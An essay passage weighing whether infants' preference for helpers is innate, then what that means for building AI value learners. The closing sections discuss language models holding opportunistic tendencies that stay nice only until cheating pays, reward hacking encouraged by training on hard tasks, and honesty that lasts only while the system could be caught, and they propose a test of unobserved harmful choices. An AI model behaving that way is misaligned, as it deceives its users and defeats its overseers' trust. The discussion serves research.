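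Even a purely social response need not be an evaluation. The P400 also responds to pointing, grasping, gaze direction, and faces with different expressions. Gredebäck and colleagues predicted a larger P400 for helpers because helping is typical social behaviour. After finding the opposite, Tan and Hamlin suggested that infants see more agency in hinderers, or that the P400 is larger for negative social stimuli. Both explanations are reasonable, but if a larger response to either character counts as social, the direction of the difference doesn't show which character infants like. An infant whose brain sorted interactions by how they look, as some visual models do, might also respond differently to the two characters without preferring either.

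Researchers could rule out many of these explanations with the lion show, in which the elephants lift the doors in the same way whether or not they know which toy the lion wants. If the P400 differed between the elephants only when they knew what the lion wanted, motion could not easily explain the difference.

### From a brain response to innateness

A specialised response at six months can still come from learning. Bakker, Daum and colleagues (2015), in *Neural correlates of action perception at the onset of functional grasping*, showed infants a hand grasping objects in a suitable or unsuitable way. When the hand used a power grasp, which closes the whole hand around an object, six-month-olds' P400 differed between suitable and unsuitable grasps. The same was true of five-month-olds who had learned to use a power grasp themselves. The P400 did not differ for precision grasps, which infants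 this young cannot make.

This pattern suggests that the P400 becomes sensitive to an action as infants learn to perform it, though brain maturation could also explain both changes. In 2016, Bakker, Sommerville and Gredebäck reported stronger evidence for learning when they found enhanced neural processing of goal-directed actions in four-month-olds after active training. If practice can shape the P400 within months, its presence at six months is little evidence that the response to helpers is unlearned.

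The helper studies also involve learning by design. An infant can't know that a blue square is a helper until it has watched the square help, so a different response to the square's picture shows that the infant learned something in the past few minutes. A baby with an innate liking for helpers would learn which character is which, but so would a baby that had merely associated one of them with a pleasant event.

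The helper–hinderer difference in the P400 did not depend reliably on whether infants were six or 12 months old. This result is compatible with both innate and learned accounts, because infants could have learned the distinction before six months, and these samples were too small to rule out a moderate change afterwards.

### What to check in a brain study

*Neural Foundations Supporting Prosocial Behaviors* (2026) cites a systematic review that found only nine EEG studies of prosocial development in infants and children. The table compares three of the studies described in this section.

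| What to check | Gredebäck and colleagues | Tan and Hamlin (EEG) | Soleimani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered component and time window | None reported | Yes, for the P400 and Nc | Yes, but the windows were slightly off |
| Average pictures of each character | 20–21 usable | 20–21 usable | 20–25 viewed |
| Infants excluded | 21 of 49 | 65 of 139 | 106 of 179 |
| Nonsocial control | Yes | No | No |
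| Link to behaviour | Not measured | P400 unrelated to reaching | None reported |

Preregistration matters because an EEG recording offers many electrodes and time windows, and some combination will probably show a difference by chance. Soleimani and colleagues found afterwards that their planned windows didn't quite fit the data, because the P400 and Nc both peaked between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They reported the planned analysis and said that corrected windows gave the same results, but stronger, which is a good way to handle the problem. The rule for discarding extreme values deserves the same scrutiny. Soleimani and colleagues used a stricter rule than Tan and Hamlin, and it removed five infants from the P400 analysis, compared with two in the earlier study.

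Excluding about half the infants is normal in this kind of research, but the babies who remain may not be typical. Most of those excluded were fussy or inattentive. Licht and colleagues found that infants with better effortful control, a measure of temperament, had brain responses more sensitive to antisocial scenes. Studies that keep only the calmest babies may therefore overstate how strongly the average baby responds.

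Claiming that a response is social requires a nonsocial control. The two studies that found a larger P400 for hinderers lack one. The control should also keep incidental features such as the climber's bounce.

The link between brain responses and behaviour is the hardest to test well. In Tan and Hamlin's EEG study, only 26 of the 62 infants who made a choice reached for the helper, but all 62 chose at the end, after they had grown bored and fussy. A better study would let infants choose while they were still alert, perhaps on a different day, and test a prediction made in advance that those with the largest P400 difference would be the most likely to pick the helper.

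## Weighing the evolutionary argument from the choice of partners

The experiments on infants leave room for learning at almost every point, so nativists also appeal to evolution. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom did so briefly in 2007, when they suggested that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. A fuller version of the argument goes like this:

1. Cooperation pays only with partners who do their share.
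2. People who can tell cooperators from cheats therefore do better than people who can't.
3. How someone treats third parties helps to show whether they are a cooperator or a cheat.
4. So natural selection favoured an ability to evaluate people by how they treat third parties.
5. So humans have this ability innately, and infants show it.

There is good evidence for the first three steps. The last two are much shakier.

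### Why it pays to choose partners well

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, distinguish partner control, where an individual is stuck with its partner and can only answer cheating with cheating, from partner choice, where it leaves for a better partner. Cleaner fish and their clients are an example of partner choice. The cleaners eat parasites off the clients, which are larger fish, but sometimes cheat by eating the clients' mucus instead. A client whose cleaner cheats tends to swim off to another one. Clients also gather information about how cleaners behave, and cleaners cooperate more when a potential client is nearby.

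That is a simple kind of evaluation, but few people would say these fish have a moral sense. So partner choice can favour evaluating others without favouring a moral sense.

People choose partners too. In experiments by Barclay and others, players tended to pick the most cooperative individuals, and those who contributed less gradually dropped out of the exchange. People are also fairly good at telling who is generous. In a 2008 study by Pradel and colleagues, 122 secondary-school students decided anonymously how much money to share, then guessed how much their classmates had shared. Their guesses were better than chance, and the more generous students tended to be friends with one another.

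Hunter-gatherers often move camp after a quarrel. But an ethnographer quoted by Baumard and colleagues reports that a man among the Chenchu of India usually has only two or three other groups to join. If his reputation is bad enough, none of them may keep him for long.

### How well people need to know each other's reputations

A person's record with others is useful only to those who can find out about it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how often they need to. In their simplest model, players pair up at random in each round, and one of each pair can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. The same two players never meet again, so nobody can return a favour directly. Defectors never help. Discriminators help unless they know that the other player refused to help when it last had the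 chance. If *q* is the probability of knowing this, a population of discriminators can keep defectors out only if

q > c/b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor loses c = 2 by helping and the recipient gains b = 5. Among discriminators, a player who helps gains 5 − 2 = 3 from one turn as recipient and one as donor. A defector loses nothing as donor, but once it has a record, it gets help only from donors who don't know about it. If q is the chance that a donor knows, the defector gains 5 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the helper's 3 if q is above 2/5. Because a defector also gets help before it has a record, the average number of rounds in a lifetime must exceed (bq + c) ÷ (bq − c) for helping to do better.

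| Chance of knowing a player's record | Helper's gain | Defector's gain | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 3.5 | No number is enough |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 | More than 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 1.5 | More than 3.7 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.5 | More than 2.6 |

Reputations work best in small groups. In simulations where about ten players saw each act, cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Modellers often assume that hunter-gatherer groups had 50 to 100 members, so people may have needed gossip to learn about acts they had not seen.

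The model explains why individuals benefit from helping when others are judging, but it explains less well why they benefit from judging. A discriminator who refuses to help a known defector damages its own record. When there are no defectors, players who help everyone do just as well as discriminators, so they can spread by chance until defectors can exploit them. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) discusses rules that excuse a refusal to help a defector, but these rules require players to know more about each other's past. In partner choice, the judge benefits directly by getting a better partner, which gives a stronger reason to think that selection favoured evaluation.

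### Infants have few partners to choose between

Being choosy about partners helps an animal only if it has more than one to choose from. Noë and Hammerstein (1994) show this in *Biological Markets* with an imaginary snake that lets a bird nest beside its eggs because the bird's tail shades them. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A short-tailed bird raises five young of its own, but a long-tailed bird raises only three.

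If only one bird applies, the snake does best to accept it however short its tail, so the bird grows a short one. If two apply, the snake can take the one with the longer tail, so both have to grow long tails. Having a choice gets the snake six surviving eggs instead of four. But when choosers lose something by comparing candidates, Noë and Hammerstein find that another outcome can also be stable, in which choosers aren't very choosy and get a worse deal.

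A baby often has no choice of partner. It can't leave its family, and it would be worse off if it rejected an inattentive parent. Even if selection favored adults who could judge partners, it doesn't follow that babies can. Noë and Hammerstein also treat mating as a biological market, and infants don't choose mates. Woo and colleagues concede that very young children arguably have little use for a moral sense if their caregivers have one.

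But Woo and colleagues also point out that babies depend on others for food, shelter and teaching. Citing the anthropologists Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes, they add that in many societies people other than the parents help care for children. Even infants might therefore benefit from judging who is likely to cooperate.

The argument is plausible if babies can influence who looks after them, perhaps by smiling at one aunt and crying with another. But a baby learns most about an aunt from how she treats the baby. Watching her with other people would help mainly when the baby doesn't know her well. So having many carers is a better reason to expect babies to judge the people who handle them than a puppet that returns a bear's ball.

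Nativists can also reply that early evaluation prepares children for later choices. A child who starts judging people in infancy gets years of practice before choosing its own friends and allies. But selection would favour such an early start only if it led to better choices later. To test this, researchers would have to follow children for years and compare the partners they chose. Early practice would also help a child who was learning the skill from scratch.

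### Selection can favour learning the skill

Even if judging others well has always affected survival and reproduction, genes need not specify how to do it. Heyes (2023) makes this point about social norms in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Reading, for instance, is important in many societies but too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for it. When a skill does affect reproduction, selection may produce only what Heyes calls "Small Ordinary" changes, simple adjustments to mechanisms that other animals also have. For example, babies who found people slightly more interesting might learn to evaluate them sooner, without any built-in idea of helping.

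Heyes thinks that children build some distinctively human abilities, which she calls cognitive gadgets, through social interaction. Cultural selection can improve these gadgets, because people pass on the versions that work. The reputation models are compatible with her view. Nowak and Sigmund assume that successful strategies spread, but players may inherit them or copy them from others. The condition q > c/b is the same in both cases, so it can't show that evaluation is innate.

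Five-year-olds are more likely to help someone they have seen help a third party than someone they have seen harm one. By that age they have had years of exposure to other people's approval and disapproval. Heyes notes that adults reveal their attitudes in emotional reactions and casual remarks even when they aren't trying to teach.

A five-month-old understands almost none of those remarks and has had little time to acquire a gadget. Heyes instead explains infants' preference for helpers by general associative learning, so her account has the same difficulties as other association accounts at that age. She is also cautious about whether morality as a whole is a gadget. In *Is morality a gadget?*, she reports searching the literature for an answer and not finding one.

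### A useful partner need not be a good person

Baumard and colleagues imagine someone who would sacrifice their own interests, and their partners', for the good of a larger group. Utilitarian philosophers might admire this person, but few people would want to go into business with them. A friend who cheats strangers on your behalf, however, may be an excellent partner. Infants can be partial in a similar way. For example, nine-month-olds preferred a character that mistreated a puppet whose tastes in food differed from their own.

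Baumard and colleagues nonetheless think that partner choice can produce real morality in the people who hope to be chosen. In their example, Bob respects other people's interests only when it benefits him, whereas Ann does so for its own sake. Ann is less likely to cheat when cheating would pay, so she is the better partner. If others can tell the difference, selection favours people like Ann.

People do seem to look for such motives. Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought best of an administrator who chose the boy quickly.

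Partner choice explains why people might have moral motives better than it explains why they would judge others morally. To choose between Ann and Bob, you only need to predict which of them will cheat. Warneken also argues, in *From partner choice to equity*, that setting merit aside to help those in need is essential to human fairness. People in need often have little to offer as partners, so partner choice does not obviously account for this.

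### What else the argument predicts

If infants evaluate others in order to choose partners, they should care about ability as well as willingness to help, since a kind but clumsy hunting partner brings home little food. Baumard and colleagues expect talented people to get a larger share of what a group produces, because they have better opportunities elsewhere.

There is some evidence that young children value ability. The toddlers preferred a competent puppet to one they thought nicer, and Baumard and colleagues also cite a 2012 study in which preschoolers considered merit when sharing things. The toddlers' choice fits the partner-choice account better than a purely moral one. But it isn't evidence of innateness, because toddlers have had plenty of time to learn that capable people get things done.

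The argument does worse on a more basic prediction. Watching how someone treats a third party helps you choose a partner only if you expect them to treat you similarly. Yet the infants tested by Pepe and colleagues apparently expected a helper to help the same character again, but not to help a new one. If younger infants are like this, they can learn little from a helping show about who would make a good partner for them.

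Evaluation should also be more useful to infants with more potential carers. Infants in large households with many carers might therefore prefer helpers more strongly than infants whose only carers are their parents. However, infants in large households probably also see more helping, so a learning account could predict the same difference.

In *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025) had chimpanzees and humans watch how actors treated others and then choose between the actors on a touchscreen. They reported no evidence that the two species chose differently. The ability to evaluate others may therefore be older than distinctively human cooperation, although both species could also have learned it.

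### How much the argument should count

The evolutionary argument can affect how likely an innate preference seems before we look at the experiments on infants. Suppose someone is 80% sure that selection favoured evaluating people by how they treat third parties. If it did, they think it was equally likely to have produced an unlearned preference or just better learning. Ignoring other ways an innate preference could have evolved, they should start out 40% confident that there is one.

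They should then update on the experiments. If an innate preference is twice as likely as a learned one to appear by five months, a sound finding of a preference at that age would raise their confidence from 40% to 57%. But if they doubt that infants need the ability so early, they may think an innate preference is no more likely than a learned one to appear by then, in which case the same finding should leave them at 40%. Someone who treated the evolutionary argument as proof would start at 100%, and no experiment could change their mind.

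Geraci and colleagues correctly describe their newborn results as consistent with theories about the evolution of cooperation. But it would be circular to use the newborns' preference to support those theories and then use the theories to argue that the preference must be innate.

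## Deciding whether an AI value learner needs built-in priors

A value learner is an AI system that infers or acquires what people value from data, behaviour or feedback. Evidence about babies doesn't by itself settle how to build one, partly because people use the word "prior" for several different things. Even if babies are born ready to favour helpers, an AI system may not have to start that way, and even if babies learn to favour them, an AI system may not be able to do the same.

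### Four things called a prior

A prior is an assumption or bias that a learner has before it sees the data in question. An AI system can have one in at least four places, and each has a rough counterpart in a baby.

| Where the prior is | In an AI system | In an infant |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the parts of the network connect, such as a separate part for tracking other agents | How the brain is wired before experience changes it |
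| Pretraining data | The text or video the system learns from before anyone gives it a task | What the infant saw and felt before the experiment |
| Training signal | What counts as success in training, such as a person's approval | What feels good or bad without any learning |
| Assumptions about behaviour | How the system gets from what people do to what they want | The expectation that agents act efficiently |

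Engineers can change any of these without changing the others. The second isn't innate in any sense, since pretraining data is a prior only relative to what the system learns next. An essay in Asterisk argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and the rules by which networks learn from errors, but have barely explored which training signals to use. A moral core like the one Hamlin proposes would probably need more than one kind of prior, because recognising help is different from liking it.

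### Why behaviour can't reveal values by itself

A value learner needs some assumptions about behaviour whether infants' social evaluation is innate or learned. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's values from its errors. They model a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

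Suppose a rabbit rolls a ball back to a bear. Here are two explanations:

- The rabbit wants the bear to have the ball, and always does what best achieves its aims.
- The rabbit wants the bear not to have the ball, and always does what worst achieves its aims.

The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the rabbit for longer won't show which is right. The second sounds silly only because we already assume that nobody is so perfectly self-defeating. Inverse planning models make the same assumption. In the softmax rule, the chance of an action depends on β multiplied by the action's utility, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predictions unchanged. The models can distinguish helpers from hinderers because their designers required β to be positive.

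When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't work here, because adding two minus signs hardly makes an explanation more complicated. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as one in which a person values nothing and just follows a fixed list of actions, or one in which a person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to describe people's actual biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but didn't prove, that this makes it more complicated than the absurd ones.

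Because people mostly agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This supports very little of what nativists claim about infants. The shared assumption could be that other people are roughly like oneself, or that they usually act sensibly. Neither has any moral content, and a baby that started with both might still have no preference between helpers and hinderers.

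The assumptions don't have to be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before a learner draws false conclusions about the reward function. Other information about a person also helps. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may have meant to take tuna. Evidence that he hates anchovies should make a learner favour the second explanation.

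De Font-Reaulx also points out that people have values their actions never reveal, so a learner could interpret every action correctly and still miss some. Most people don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, for example, but have never had occasion to show it. He suggests that learners infer such preferences from other values, such as a concern for health. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching flu is worth −10 to Miriam and that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, even if its only benefit is preventing flu. A learner that saw only the vaccination might conclude that she enjoys injections, whereas one that inferred that she wants to avoid flu could also predict that she would avoid a coughing colleague.

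### Learning altruism from behaviour and from approval

Two sets of experiments show how much of a value a machine can acquire without a built-in liking for it. In the first, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 300 adults in the United States to play a video game in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The onions were closer in the participant's kitchen, and the participant could pass some to the other cook, but doing so left less time to make their own soup. In the first round, the 110 participants who identified as Latino passed 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and the 190 who identified as White passed 0.14.

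The researchers then trained AI agents by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The training data were 2,958 onion deliveries, including 476 to the other cook. The agent trained on Latino participants came to value sharing more than the agent trained on White participants, and the difference remained in six new kitchen layouts and in a new game about giving away money. In that game, the agent trained on Latino participants valued the other player having money 0.27 times as much as having money of its own, compared with 0.08 times for the agent trained on White participants.

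The agents learned from people how altruistic to be, but they didn't have to discover that altruism was possible, because the designers described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, one of which recorded whether the other cook was holding an onion. The designers also decided by hand that an onion in one game corresponded to money in the other. No people played the money game, so we don't know whether the agents' generosity there matched that of the people they learned from. The difference between the human groups may not be purely cultural, since 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers note that gender also influenced how people played.

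The agents cared about the other cook's onions only because the designers had them pursue whatever reward function they inferred. An agent that wanted to exploit generous people could use the same inference. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tried to explain how a learner might come to hold a value as its own. Their simulated learner moved around a small grid, losing 0.045 in reward for each step forward. A caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and an ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square because moving now only reduced its reward.

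A second learner also trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the learner used these predictions in place of the rewards and kept reaching the square as often as if the caregiver had stayed. The same method worked in a helping task, where a boulder blocked another character's path and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that character reached its goal. After the caregiver left, the learner kept moving boulders out of the way in new grids.

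Here a machine acquired a lasting motive to help without starting with one, but it did start with a motive to please the caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume this social motivation by adding the caregiver's reward to the reward from the environment in the formula for the learner's utility.

The learner also needed enough feedback. When the network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the learner collected more and more internal reward by moving in loops and reached the square less often. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, which would teach it to value moving boulders whether or not this helped anyone.

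### Eight videos or 28,000

Both of these learners received neat descriptions of their worlds, whereas infants have to work out from moving shapes who wants what. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) compared machines with infants on this earlier step. Each test showed eight videos of a shape moving around a grid, followed by either an expected or an unexpected ending. In the preference test, a version of Woodward's reaching experiment, a model passed if its prediction error was larger when the shape switched to the other object than when it went to the same object in a new place.

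The researchers trained three neural networks on up to 28,000 practice episodes. The networks scored 26%, 48% and 48% on the test of preferences, where guessing would score 50%. Two of them mostly expected the shape to go to whichever object was closer. The networks were very good at predicting that a shape would take a short path, but those two expected this almost as much from a shape that had earlier made pointless detours. When 11-month-olds later took the same tests, they did treat the shapes as rational and as having goals.

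These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small and trained only on the benchmark's own videos, whereas today's general-purpose models learn from a large share of what people have written and filmed. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak performance on Ying and colleagues' animations is already out of date. The lasting lesson is that a learner without the right assumptions may need thousands of examples where an infant needs eight, though the infant has also had most of a year to watch people.

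### Whether kindness needs a reward of its own

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has made the most detailed case that human kindness depends on something innate that AI would lack. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing little, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix the steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from.

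Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that learning about other people can't make anyone care about them. If you see Ahmed queueing for ice cream, you learn that he wants ice cream and that queueing is how to get it. But you will join him only if you already like ice cream or have some drive to do as others do. Soldiers and hunters also work out what others want, in order to kill them. So Byrnes thinks people become kind because the brain's steering subsystem makes them feel good when a friend is happy and when others approve of them.

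The steering subsystem has no concept of a friend, so it isn't obvious how it could reward anything so abstract. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. A baby laughs when tickled because of an innate response to mild danger in a safe setting. As the circuits learn which other situations produce that response, the child starts to laugh at jokes.

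If this is right, a baby could come to like helpers without any innate idea of helping. It might start with a simple pleasure in other people's contentment, then learn that contentment tends to follow help. Of the four kinds of prior, the innate part would be a training signal. Learning accounts also require that infants find something pleasant from the start, so Byrnes's theory is compatible with most of them. The experiments with helpers and hinderers can hardly test his theory, because it allows the preference to appear at almost any age.

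The evidence for the theory is indirect. According to the essay in Asterisk, a 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the regions Byrnes assigns to steering, as we might expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. Other researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant. But a mouse that dislikes being alone isn't necessarily kind, and the essay concedes that Byrnes has not fully worked out how particular social instincts arise.

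Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI systems to learn by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do, and to be ruthless unless programmers give them something like human social rewards. Nobody yet knows how to do that. He makes an exception for language models, because they learn to behave by imitating people. He grants in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that they act to some extent as if they had a drive for approval. How much his warning matters therefore depends on his forecast of how future systems will learn, which many AI researchers reject.

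Copying human drives might not be enough either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AI system could extend its sympathy to teddy bears or withhold it from people. He also considers whether people stay honest partly because they risk getting caught, a risk that would not restrain a system far more capable than anyone watching it.

Those who think learning from rich data is enough can point to how much human values vary. Oliveira and colleagues propose that AI systems pick up the values of the community they work in, as children do. *Alignment is social* (2025) adds that human societies rely on shared judgments about which behaviour is acceptable, rather than on giving everyone the same innate preferences. Byrnes could accept both points. Children learn very different norms, but he would say they learn to care about norms because approval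 feels good.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik appeals instead to caregiving, as a model for how people might raise an artificial agent rather than just program it. The simulations by Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this could work, but only if the agent already responds to a caregiver, as babies do from very early on. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton reverses the roles and suggests that AI systems might need a maternal instinct toward people, since mothers let much weaker babies control them. In both versions, care works because at least one of the two already has the right motives.

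### Whether infancy is like pretraining

A baby spends months taking in sights and sounds before it can do much. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack et al., 2024) compares this period to the pretraining of an AI model. Young infants know too few words to learn from labels, and can do too little to learn much from the results of their actions. But they can find patterns in what they see and hear, which should make later skills easier to learn. If so, babies might learn a good deal about helping just by watching, without any built-in preparation for it.

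In *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* (2025), Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu replied that infants are never this passive. Within weeks of birth, babies cry to get particular results, and between two and five months they begin to make sounds specifically to get adults to answer. Zettersten and colleagues also point out that if a long helpless period were useful preparation, babies who started moving early should do worse later, but babies who walk earlier tend to talk earlier.

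That last correlation is weak evidence, since a generally healthy or fast-developing baby might do both. The sticky-mittens experiments, which the reply also cites, may show practice triggering an ability instead of teaching it. The general objection still matters for value learning, because Cusack and colleagues themselves say that what infants learn in this period is not yet connected to what they do. Pretraining of that kind could teach a baby to tell helpers from hinderers, but something else would have to make the baby reach for the helper.

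### What infants can't settle for engineers

Proof that babies have an innate preference for helpers wouldn't show that an AI system needs one. The preference may have evolved because babies have little time to learn and could be harmed by their mistakes, whereas engineers can give a machine millions of examples and correct it before anyone relies on it. An innate preference might also be one that nobody would want to copy, such as nine-month-olds' preference for a character that mistreated a puppet whose tastes differed from the infants' own.

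An innate preference in babies would still be a reason to try building one into an AI. Engineers would learn more from testing this directly than from another study of six-month-olds. Researchers could give one version of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner a small built-in reward whenever another character reaches its goal, then compare it with the original. The prior would be worth having if that version needed much less feedback from the caregiver, or kept helping when feedback was too sparse for the original.

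If babies instead learn to like helpers, machines still might not learn this easily. A baby learns with a body that feels hunger and comfort, from people who respond to it all day, and perhaps with innate rewards for their attention. Without these, the same experience might teach a machine only to predict what people do, since nothing is rewarding for a machine until somebody defines its training signal. The experience is also hard to supply. A child gets years of individual attention, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner needed thousands of rounds to learn to reach a square.

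### Judging well and caring

Language models are the best evidence that a machine can acquire evaluative judgment without innate social rewards. A model given the story of the bear and the two rabbits will identify the rabbit who returned the ball as the kinder one. It learned to do this mainly from text, in which people constantly praise, blame and apologise. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare to a caregiver's feedback.

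Language models show that an AI system can get good moral judgment from its pretraining data, with no built-in knowledge of helping. They are weaker evidence about babies, because five-month-olds can't read and the people who wrote the training text already had whatever innate equipment humans have. A model can learn the results of that equipment from the text without having the equipment itself.

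Someone can be good at judging kindness without being kind. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what a decent person would do and use that knowledge to seem trustworthy. Byrnes says that attempts to teach psychopaths to care about others have sometimes only made them better at pretending to care.

In language models, social judgment and behaviour are more closely connected than this suggests. Pretraining teaches a model to produce the text it predicts. People who write kindly usually go on doing so, so the model picks up the behaviour along with the judgment. Byrnes accepts this, but argues that later training can weaken the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's tendencies after pretraining are reliably nice, 5% are nice only until there is something to gain by not being nice, and 35% are rude or incoherent. Training on people's ratings can remove the rude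 and incoherent tendencies, but raters can't tell the reliable ones from the opportunistic ones, so those remain in a ratio of 12 to 1. If training on difficult tasks then rewards success by any means, and makes the opportunistic tendencies three times as common relative to the reliable ones, the ratio falls to 4 to 1.

Nobody has measured these proportions, and developers can affect them, for example by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Byrnes cites users' reports that models trained in this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones, but such reports are weak evidence of how the models behave in general. A better test would resemble the one in which infants had to give up a larger treat to avoid a mean character. Researchers could give a model a task on which it would score higher by harming someone, with no sign that anyone would notice, and then ask it separately whether the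 harmful act was wrong. If the model called the act wrong but had chosen it anyway, it would have learned to make moral judgments that don't guide its actions.
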